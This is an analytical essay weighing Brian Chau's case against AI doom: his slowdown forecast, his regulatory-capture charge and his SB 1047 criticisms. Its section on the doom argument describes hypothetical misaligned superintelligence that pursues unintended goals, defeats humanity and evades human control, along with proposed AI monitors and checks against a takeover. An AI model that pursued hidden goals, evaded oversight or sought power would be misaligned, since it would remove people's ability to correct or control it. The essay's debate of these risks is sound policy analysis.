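# Brian Chau's case against AI existential risk and AI doomers

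## Who Brian Chau is and which parts of the doom argument he rejects

Brian Chau is a writer and former machine learning engineer. Mostly in 2023 and 2024, he argued that fears of AI wiping out humanity rest on wrong assumptions, that the rules proposed to address them would shield large companies from competition, and that AI should develop faster. He graduated from the University of Waterloo in Canada, has a background in pure mathematics, and won international awards in computer science. He found an audience with his newsletter and podcast, From the New World. In 2024 he moved into Washington policy as founding executive director of Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit that opposes restrictions on AI. He has since left that post, and the group's *About Us* page lists him among its alumni.

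The danger he disputes is called existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future. Critics call people who think advanced AI is likely to cause extinction "doomers", a label Chau's podcast hosts use freely. Chau uses the funder Open Philanthropy's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

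Accelerationists want AI to develop faster under fewer restrictions. Their best-known camp is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. One of its founders, Guillaume Verdon, joined the Alliance's board, but Chau distanced himself somewhat from e/acc. He told an interviewer when the Alliance launched that e/acc has positions on the meaning of life and that he thinks of himself as a more practical person.

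### The argument for doom

The argument Chau opposes has many versions. The best-known comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, and they treat this book as the nearest thing to one. Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) reviews the book and quotes it at length. In simplified form, the argument has four premises.

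1. Someone will build superhuman AI, perhaps soon. Company executives openly plan to, profit pushes them on, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones.
2. Its goals will not match ours by default. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and let an optimization algorithm adjust them until the system performs well. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell what behavior they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They add that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the plain sense in which a chess engine wants to win, and that the trainers do not get to choose exactly which things. Their comparison is with evolution, which favored humans who survive and reproduce and ended up with humans who crave ice cream.
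3. It will be able to defeat us. It could think thousands of times faster than people do, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody sees coming. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.
4. We will not get a second try. Engineers usually learn from failures. With superhuman intelligence, Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

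The conclusion needs all four, so a critic only has to break one. It matters a good deal which one, though.

### A quarrel about dates

Brian Chau's first objection was about timing. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* (2023) was addressed to effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes AI risk unusually seriously. Chau told them that the severity of their worries about a superintelligence able to overthrow governments comes from "incorrect assumptions". He meant the assumption that machine learning will keep progressing at its current pace or faster. He expected the methods behind that progress to stall within ten years, and put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5 percent.

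That essay does not address the premises about goals, power or second chances. In June 2023, a weekly AI newsletter described Chau as still worried about what would happen if AGI arrived, but not expecting it soon. The essay clearly supports the part about timing, but it is harder to tell whether Chau was worried about AGI itself. He wrote that "the stakes are high", but he meant the stakes on both sides, including the harm of regulating too much. He closed by endorsing the hope of policy writers Jon Askonas and Samuel Hammond that safety research would focus less on extreme tail risks and more on the reliability of systems people are likely to deploy. Someone could hold that view about priorities while accepting every premise except the one about timing.

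"Doom is far off" and "doom is false" are different claims, and a little arithmetic makes the difference plain. For any year T:

P(doom by T) = P(superhuman AI by T) × P(doom, given superhuman AI by T)

Chau's 5 percent is a ceiling on the first factor for 2043, since a superhuman AI would also count as AGI, but it doesn't affect the second. For someone who thinks superhuman AI would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, Chau's forecast implies a risk of at most half a percent. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. For someone that sure, the ceiling is nearly 5 percent. Chau's forecast greatly reduces the risk in both cases, but it doesn't make the risk negligible for someone who already believes the rest of the argument. Kraus finds the case for doom unproven but still calls even a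 small chance of extinction arguably too high.

The two claims also need different evidence. Chip performance, training costs and benchmark scores can help estimate when advanced AI will arrive, but not what goals a trained system will end up with or whether it could beat us. Evidence about timing also becomes outdated, so someone reassured only by a distant arrival date has to start worrying when that date moves closer.

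Chau and MIRI disagreed sharply about timing. In *The Problem*, MIRI writes that AI more capable than any human could arrive within a year or two, and that it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. In 2023, Chau gave odds of better than nineteen to one that AI of roughly that kind would not arrive within the next twenty years.

But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on the early date. They spend little of the book on forecasts and claim only that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". The book's thesis, like its title, is conditional. If Chau were right about 2043, their argument would be unchanged, but there would be more time to act on it.

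A reader who commented under Chau's essay made a practical version of this point. The reader had also once argued that progress would soon slow, had lost credibility to people who predicted otherwise, and still thought a slowdown was possible, perhaps even likely. But the reader wrote that safety work should cover the whole range of outcomes, because short timelines are the most dangerous and the most neglected. Chau doesn't answer this argument in his essay, and a forecast of under 5 percent doesn't by itself refute it.

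### Alignment and bad analogies

Chau's disagreement had widened by March 2024, when he appeared on a podcast with the political commentator Richard Hanania. According to the description of the episode, CSPI Podcast's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024), he explained why he is not worried about the alignment problem and objected that many people who write about AI risk think in flawed analogies and know little about the underlying technology. In *The Man in the Arena*, Hanania later recalled that they discussed why Chau is "not worried about the technology killing us all".

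On its face, this is an attack on the premise about goals, and so a claim that doom is false. But the episode description is only a summary and leaves out his reasons. He might think that ordinary training gives AI systems acceptable goals, that engineers will fix bad ones as they turn up, or that no misaligned system will be strong enough to matter. In the last case, his objection about alignment is the same as his objection about timing. The links accompanying the episode somewhat support this last possibility, since they include his essay on diminishing returns and an item on the limits of current machine learning techniques. The following month he talked with Nathan Labenz, another AI podcaster, and the notes for Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024) also cite the slowdown essay for his view of AI progress. The summary in those notes does not mention extinction.

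The charge that doomers do not know the technology is weak as a general claim. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of the three leading AI labs signed it, as did many senior researchers. Their judgment may be wrong, but they know how a neural network works. The charge may well fit a fair number of commentators, and the podcast description applies it to people who write on the topic rather than to everyone who worries about AI.

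The complaint about analogies is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training will produce alien goals, and space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security to argue that alignment is extraordinarily hard. Kraus, who is no ally of Chau's, makes the same complaint in detail. No engineer supervised evolution or could pause it, inspect the results, try clever test cases and make changes. AI companies do all of these things while trying to sell a useful product and obey the law. When Yudkowsky and Soares list ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, Kraus replies that this is another analogy, and that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while today's AI was developed from mostly harmless chat assistants.

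So an opponent can refute many of the comparisons. But engineers still train these systems, cannot read the result, and judge it by its behavior, whether or not the ice cream comparison holds. This does not prove that the systems' goals will be lethal, but anyone who says not to worry about alignment needs to explain why unreadable systems will turn out fine, not just list the other side's bad metaphors.

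People other than Chau have made the most developed objections about power and second chances. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, because cheap AI monitors could read a stronger system's memories and messages, laboratories could tighten their security, and billions of other capable AI agents might oppose a system that tried to take over. He also doubts that we get only one try, since developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail in space. The dispute depends largely on whether capability jumps sharply at some threshold, as it arguably did between chimpanzees and humans. If capability rises gradually,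 practice on weaker systems carries over, and the premise that we get only one try becomes much weaker. Chau's forecast of a slowdown would support this objection, because slow progress leaves more time for practice, but he does not make that argument in the essay.

Even completely solving alignment would leave part of the question of existential risk open, because a perfectly obedient system can still help someone make a plague. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with how much easier it would make building dangerous technologies. He writes that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

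### Past alarms

Chau also challenges all four premises at once by treating the doom argument as a familiar kind of mistake. In a July 2023 thread, he presented warnings about technology as a pattern that goes back centuries. *The Alliance for the Future Manifesto* (2024), which he published in his newsletter, develops this argument further: "Every age has its techno-nihilists". According to the manifesto, earlier opponents tried to halt electric power, cars, aircraft, vaccination and computing, and today's opponents of machine learning are their heirs.

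The comparison to past fears about technology is also an analogy, and it deserves the same scrutiny as the ones about ice cream. It legitimately lowers the prior, the probability you assign to a warning before you look at its content. Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in a thousand about new technology proves right, so the prior is one in a thousand. If the specific argument about how training shapes goals is fifty times more likely to hold up in a world where the danger is real than in one where it is not, the probability rises to nearly one in twenty. You may think the factor should be two, or that the argument shouldn't change the probability at all, but you can only judge that by examining the argument, however many people once feared electricity.

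The list is also selective, because it names only technologies that worked out. Asbestos, leaded gasoline and the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer all sold for decades before governments acted on the harm. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though people still dispute how many. The designers were the world's leading experts on the device, which is a problem for the view that worrying about a technology should be left to those who understand it.

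Using the record against a warning of extinction has another problem. Opponents of cars and vaccines mostly feared injury, illness or social decay, so we can learn only a little from their errors about how often people wrongly predict human extinction. The record also could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would survive to add it.

### What sort of optimist

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, sorted people who are not worried about AGI into three positions. Business-as-usual-ism holds that AGI will not be very capable, improve very fast, or be too hard to regulate and make safe. All-superintelligences-are-good-ism holds that an AGI may be able to kill everyone, but that sufficiently smart minds are nice or that extinction would be for the best. Blind empiricism holds that guessing about the future is unscientific, and that people should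 build the technology and respond to dangers after they occur. These are an opponent's labels, but they are useful for placing Chau.

His essay belongs to business-as-usual-ism and is better than most examples of it. Bensinger complained that many people in this camp have a vibe and never say which technical features they are predicting. Chau named the features and attached a probability and a year, so events could prove him wrong. The argument from past alarms is closer to a blend of business as usual and blind empiricism that Bensinger also described, in which safety is the null hypothesis and the whole burden of proof falls on those who are alarmed. Neither the essay nor the manifesto contains the idea that a superintelligence would be kind to us because it is smart.

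The most recent dated record of Chau's view is *Brian Chau*, a 29 January 2025 episode of Razib Khan's podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to its description, Chau argued for an anti-catastrophist position and also that scaling up AI systems had begun to hit diminishing returns, so he was still making both kinds of claim. Khan subtitled the episode "Two years into the AI-age, and no doom in sight". Yudkowsky and Soares would also have predicted no doom by then, since they fear systems that nobody had built yet.

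## The forecast that AI progress will slow down

In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* (2023), Chau told effective altruists that they overestimated the speed of AI progress. He planned three parts, on hardware, algorithms and data, and expected the same slowdown in each. He began with hardware, and it is unclear whether he ever published the other two. That leaves a large gap in his argument, because his conclusion is about machine learning as a whole, and much of the speedup after 2023 came from new training methods, which hardware arguments don't cover.

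### Why the gains should run out

Chau thinks the most important way engineers have sped up AI is parallelization, which means doing many calculations at the same time. A neural network mostly adds and multiplies long lists and grids of numbers. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. Graphics chips (GPUs) can do many more calculations in parallel than ordinary processors, and when researchers adopted them, training and running models immediately became several times faster. It annoys Chau when people credit Moore's law, the trend toward smaller transistors. He says most of the improvement came from reorganizing chips around parallel arithmetic.

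Reorganizing mostly yields a one-time gain. Programmers write in languages that people can read, and other programs translate their code into instructions for the chip. This automatic translation wastes much of the chip's capacity, especially if the chip was designed for graphics. Chau compares this to using the world's most powerful nuclear plant to run a giant flashlight, then shining the flashlight on solar panels to supply the public with electricity. During the 2010s, engineers removed much of this waste by writing low-level code by hand for common machine learning operations, and Google built chips just for this work. A brilliant engineer might still improve on a junior engineer's hand-written code, but only slightly compared with what both gain over automatic translation.

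Hand-tuning also favors existing designs. Engineers write a separate piece of tuned code, called a kernel, for each operation. A model that needs new operations runs slowly until somebody writes kernels for them, so researchers have a reason to keep making small changes to designs that already run fast.

Spreading a calculation over more chips usually doesn't make the calculation any smaller, and moving data between the chips takes extra time and electricity. Top labs had been able to afford this, but they lacked people who knew how to divide the work. Chau expected the cost of hardware to become the constraint instead.

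Chau concluded that the methods behind AI progress follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out. He thought they had either stagnated already or probably would within ten years.

The hardware data behind this were thin, as Chau acknowledged. In the comparison he rated most highly, industrial chips improved most in 2016 and 2017, but consumer chips improved most with the newest model, from 2019. He suggested that consumer products were lagging behind. He told readers not to draw a definite conclusion from the data, which he meant only to narrow the possibilities.

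### Ten times the size, a hundred times the cost

Chau's most concrete example comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. It estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, would cost about $300 million to train. Training would take about three months on 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A model with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years, even on a million A100s.

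The cost rises a hundredfold because a larger model also needs more training text. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads. For each token, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A common recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

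- 1 trillion parameters: 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations
- 10 trillion parameters: 6 × 10¹³ × (2 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute. At a fixed price per operation, the cost rises from $300 million to $30 billion. The chip estimates are roughly consistent with this, with ten times as many chips running for eight to ten times as long.

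The example depends heavily on its fixed price, which assumes the same chip, rental rate and training recipe. It also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token, although other designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. And it assumes that making a model better means making it bigger. SemiAnalysis pointed out that better designs would raise the limit, and Chau agreed. He used the example to show that growth which had once been unconstrained now involved a tradeoff. He is right about that, but growth can involve a tradeoff without coming close to stagnating.

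### The forecasts and the first replies

Chau forecast that AI progress in general "is slowing down or close to slowing down" and that AGI had less than a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2043. He said economic forecasts "should assume that AI capabilities are relatively close to the current day capabilities", meaning those of 2023. He thought it possible but improbable that progress would accelerate instead. He also thought that widespread use of the existing models would be an economic revolution, even without further improvement.

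Chau anticipated the objection that a new source of growth can replace an exhausted one. He answered that innovation in manufacturing, transport, chemistry and medicine had slowed drastically anyway. His forecast therefore depends largely on whether AI in 2023 was more like those fields or still had plenty of new sources of growth.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, thought AI still had plenty of room to improve. He replied in June 2023 that investment of money, time and attention was growing by orders of magnitude. He said some methods might be near their limits, but he kept coming across ideas he would try if he had the resources, many of them obvious and still untested. He added that hardware had repeatedly seemed to run out of improvements and then improved anyway.

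The Effective Altruism Forum reader who had given up a similar slowdown forecast noted that the chip comparison had only four data points, and that other data showed computing power per dollar doubling every two or three years for nearly two decades. The reader found no argument for the claim that easy gains from hand-tuned code were exhausted, and expected AI programming assistants to start writing such code, which would help new designs catch up with old ones.

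The same reader cited estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 9 or 16 months. If those rates applied to Chau's $30 billion model, and computing power per dollar also doubled every two and a half years, the cost would fall a hundredfold in about four years at the faster rate and six at the slower. The model would then cost $300 million between 2027 and 2029. This is optimistic because, as the reader warned, the estimates are about matching existing performance with less compute and may not apply to the most advanced models. Still, it shows how much Chau's example depends on a fixed price.

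### The same argument in January 2025

By late 2024 many people in the industry were talking about a slowdown. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* described a quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley that breakthroughs from large models might be slowing. A writer at the economics site Econlib had been telling people in AI that feeding language models more data brought severely diminishing returns.

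Chau recorded his conversation with Khan in this climate. The episode's description mentions the expectation that simply throwing more resources at the same problems will keep making AI more powerful. If Chau's remarks on diminishing returns were aimed at that expectation, his claim is narrower than the one from 2023, because AI could keep improving by other means even if adding resources stopped working.

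They also discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek had reported training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for just $5.6 million. Such a low cost eases the worry that only giants can afford AI, but it also counts against a forecast that rising costs will slow progress. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, noted that machine learning had always become cheaper over time and that the gains that help small companies catch up would probably also help other companies build more.

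### Did progress slow?

AI progress did not slow down. The research group Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found a clear acceleration around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models. These models practice on problems with checkable answers and learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in November with much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue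 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that one plausible kind of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is the relevant measure for a slowdown, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

In another study, METR examined AI progress inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research and observed no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration.

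That explanation is open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared OpenAI and Anthropic on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's about doubled in late 2025. Perhaps each company got a one-time boost from reasoning training, like taking out the flashlight, and Anthropic got it later. But even on this account, each company's progress then settled into a faster steady rate. A field can keep moving quickly as long as people keep finding one-time gains.

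AI has made large gains in mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers, which suits training by trial and error. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had started producing groundbreaking results in the field, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Some of the record favors Chau. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for tracking this number and released OpenAI's figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

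When Chau talked about diminishing returns in January 2025, pretraining at OpenAI was in fact improving slowly, at 0.022 a year. Overfeed.news lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. At the slower rate, an improvement as large as the one between those two models would take more than three and a half years.

Slow progress in pretraining didn't mean that AI was improving slowly. Reasoning models arrived during this period, and pretraining loss doesn't measure what they gain from later training, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The slow period may not reflect a natural limit. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,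 considers the new data conclusive evidence against a plateau, and Kaplan's chart for Anthropic also shows loss falling.

The sevenfold acceleration doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR sees no matching break in two broader capability indices. This hardly matters for Chau's forecast, which required the trend to slow down.

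All S-curves flatten eventually, but predicting when is very hard. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects failed attempts to do so, including years of official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school made a similar mistake when it fitted curves to METR's time horizons, and the next model released contradicted its forecast. Chau had good reasons to expect particular methods to stop producing gains, but much less basis for saying that nothing would replace them by a given date.

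### AGI by 2043, and the economy until then

The 2043 forecast is unresolved and has 17 years left. Current systems do not meet the definition Chau used, which requires the ability to do nearly all economically valuable tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much as progress in programming and mathematics.

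In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) sees a similar gap in ordinary work. He compared extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, AGI is further off than the most dramatic charts imply.

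Even so, the reasoning behind Chau's "less than 5 percent" no longer supports that number, because he expected a slowdown that hasn't happened. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2023 he gave progress a one in ten chance of not slowing. His forecast would then be consistent with AGI being almost 50 percent likely if progress didn't slow, since a tenth of 50 percent is 5 percent. Chau may well have a different number by now.

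Chau's advice to economists has already failed. Anyone who planned around the AI of 2023 would have missed reasoning models and the large gains in programming and mathematics that came with them. Naam's objection doesn't support Chau on this point, because Naam still calls the capabilities found in real work impressive.

### What holds in the cost argument

Chau was right that more compute brings diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a chart for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in which scores on a mathematics competition rise with the logarithm of compute. Roughly:

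score ≈ a + b × log(compute)

Here a and b are constants, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and each further gain of that size requires ten times as much additional compute as the last. If compute grows tenfold every few years, the score rises steadily despite diminishing returns per dollar, and progress can even accelerate if compute or algorithms improve fast enough. This is why *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* reserves the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known scaling laws predict. For progress to slow, Chau needed either such results or an end to the growth in compute and efficiency.

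Spending has kept growing. The largest technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and equipment. That money pays for serving customers as well as training models, but at this level of spending, a $30 billion training run seems much more affordable than it did in 2023.

But the companies can't increase their spending tenfold many more times, since even one more such increase would take it into the trillions of dollars a year. Once budgets grow more slowly, progress will have to come from cheaper chips and better methods, and it could slow if those don't make up the difference. Chau's ten-year forecast that the old methods would stagnate runs until 2033.

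## The charge that warnings of extinction serve regulatory capture

Chau also asks who gains from warnings of extinction. Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving established firms by shutting out their competitors. Many people suspected it in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, implored Congress to regulate AI, as Fortune (2024) recounts. The charge runs together three claims:

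- **Motive:** AI companies promote fear of their own technology to win protection from rivals.
- **Effect:** Safety rules favor large firms, whatever anyone intends.
- **Ideology:** Well-funded nonprofits use the law to impose an extreme belief on everyone else.

Chau makes all three charges, about motive, ideology and effect. In the Alliance for the Future manifesto, he accuses "legacy players" of trying to regulate newer competitors out of existence (motive) and "well-funded activists" of trying to stop AI (ideology). His 2024 essays against a California bill are mostly about effect and ideology. In June, he wrote in his newsletter, From the New World, that the bill would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups" and that an extreme ideology might capture California, and by August he was blaming "Doomer billionaires".

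The claims about motive and ideology fit together poorly, because companies stoking a fear they don't share would be cynical, while donors with an extreme belief in extinction would be sincere. Both claims can be true of different people, but not of the same person.

None of the three claims shows that the danger is unreal. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but their profit isn't evidence of how often houses burn down. A suspect motive is a good reason to trust someone's word less, but not to ignore their argument. The claim about effects matters more for policy, because a law that shuts out competitors may be bad even if the danger is real.

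### The paper with 24 authors

In November 2023, Chau posted a thread about a paper with 24 authors, arguing that the premises of existential risk lead to total authoritarianism. His essay version, *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, links to the paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Seven of the 24 listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so it was reasonable to look for self-interest.

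Anderljung and colleagues discuss highly capable general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They name three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once they release it, and models spread quickly. They want governments to support and enforce safety standards and to make developers register and report what they are doing. The strictest option they consider is requiring a government license to release such a model, and possibly to develop one, as with drugs, aircraft and banks. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk work and thought it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

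Chau calls the three difficulties "synonyms for freedom" and writes that the authors directly say they want regulatory capture. They don't say this, and they list capture among the dangers of their own proposal, along with the concentration of power in licensed companies and the abuse of power by governments. Their suggested protections include independent expertise, a waiting period before regulators can work for the companies they regulated, and subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. You can doubt that these protections would work, especially when people from the largest companies helped write the paper.

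"Total authoritarianism" is not a fair description either. Governments license drugs and aircraft without becoming totalitarian, and Chau partly concedes the point when he praises the plan for targeting AI and hardware companies rather than ordinary users.

The better argument behind Chau's exaggeration is that watching a few companies is enough only while training a dangerous model takes enormous resources. If millions of people could train one, a government determined to prevent it would have to watch them all. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that policy might then have to focus more on how people use AI and on defending against dangerous uses. That is a reasonable answer for someone who thinks society could survive some failures, but someone who thinks a single misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone can't rely on it. Chau's argument is therefore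 a serious problem for the most pessimistic view, but not for the paper he was attacking.

### SB 1047, claim by claim

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill, and Chau's Alliance campaigned against it. Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, so some of Chau's criticisms that were accurate in April were out of date by the summer.

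The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) let the developer of a covered model claim a "limited duty exemption" by certifying that the model had no hazardous capability. Otherwise the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a testing plan, and certify compliance every year. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

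Chau's objection to the definition of a covered model was sound. The April text covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model with "similar or greater performance" to what that much compute would achieve in 2024. Chau pointed out that this would cover startups whose models were efficient enough to stay under the compute limit. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 9 to 16 months, then after four years a model could reach that performance with between an eighth and a fortieth of the compute, so the clause would have covered much cheaper models every year.

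Wiener replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the bill would spare the vast majority of startups, but said he was considering changes to the definition. On 5 June, an amended text from the California Legislature dropped the performance clause. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute at market prices. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the two thresholds were roughly equivalent at the time.

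This amendment also undermined Chau's forecast. He had written that the bill would probably cover at least one model within a year and "a wide range of models in roughly four years", partly because compute was getting cheaper. Under the June text, cheaper compute would instead remove models from the bill's coverage. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, $100 million would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ operations after four years, and a model trained with fewer would not be covered. The R Street Institute and other opponents objected to this in a coalition letter, saying a competitor could train a model six months later and face no regulation.

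The four years run until mid-2028. Counting the models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations won't settle the forecast for the amended bill, because each must also pass the cost test. Even a long list of models that pass both tests wouldn't show that the bill burdened small companies, because few small companies spend $100 million on one training run.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Chau's 2023 essay on diminishing returns, in which he held the price of compute fixed. A year later, he expected falling prices to let many developers build models above a threshold that only the largest models could reach at the time.

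Chau's next complaint was about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The April text defined a "derivative model" as a copy of a model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. Chau wrote that if an AI wrote a harmless introductory email and a criminal added a link to malware, the developer could be liable. This is very unlikely under the April text. The harm would have to be on the scale of a mass-casualty weapon or $500 million in damage, and the model would have to make it significantly easier to cause, which is doubtful when almost anyone can write an introductory email.

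But modified models were a real problem for developers. The bill required them, before releasing a covered model, to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using it or a derivative to cause a catastrophe. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can block a customer, but one that has released the weights can't take them back. Under the April text, a modified copy counted as a derivative however much someone retrained it. The June text excluded copies fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training compute, but Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) still worried in August that the bill would harm open source.

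This is also the best argument for the effect claim. Many startups build on models that larger companies give away. If the law made those companies stop, startups would have fewer models to modify, even though the law imposed no duties on the startups themselves. Other parts of the bill would have helped small firms. The bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and the April text required developers selling access to covered models to publish uniform prices. Chau mentions neither provision in his June essay.

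He gave more attention to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would oversee the rules. The Alliance's campaign called it unaccountable and said it had "police powers". Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics, correctly listed this among the campaign's false claims. Under the April text, the Division would review reports, write guidance, charge fees to cover its costs and advise the Attorney General, who alone could sue.

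Chau had a stronger argument in his calmer complaint that the Division could change the standards. Developers who did not qualify for the exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's, so its guidance was effectively binding. In *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, the policy writer Dean Ball added that the Division would issue guidance on which models the bill covered, and could conceivably extend its own reach.

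The campaign's worst claim was that the Division could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Chau's June essay put it less wildly but still said the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". The only crime involved was perjury in the certifications. Wiener answered that perjury means intentionally lying to the government and that nobody is convicted of it for an honest mistake. The April text also protected developers who mistakenly claimed the exemption in good faith, provided they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model.

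Chau cited a state estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on additional incarceration. The estimate suggests that officials expected some perjury convictions, but not that they expected to imprison people for bad forecasts. Ball asked the better question of what would count as lying when a developer had to certify that nobody could misuse a model. The April text required developers claiming the exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is frightening to certify when nobody fully understands these systems. The June text required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

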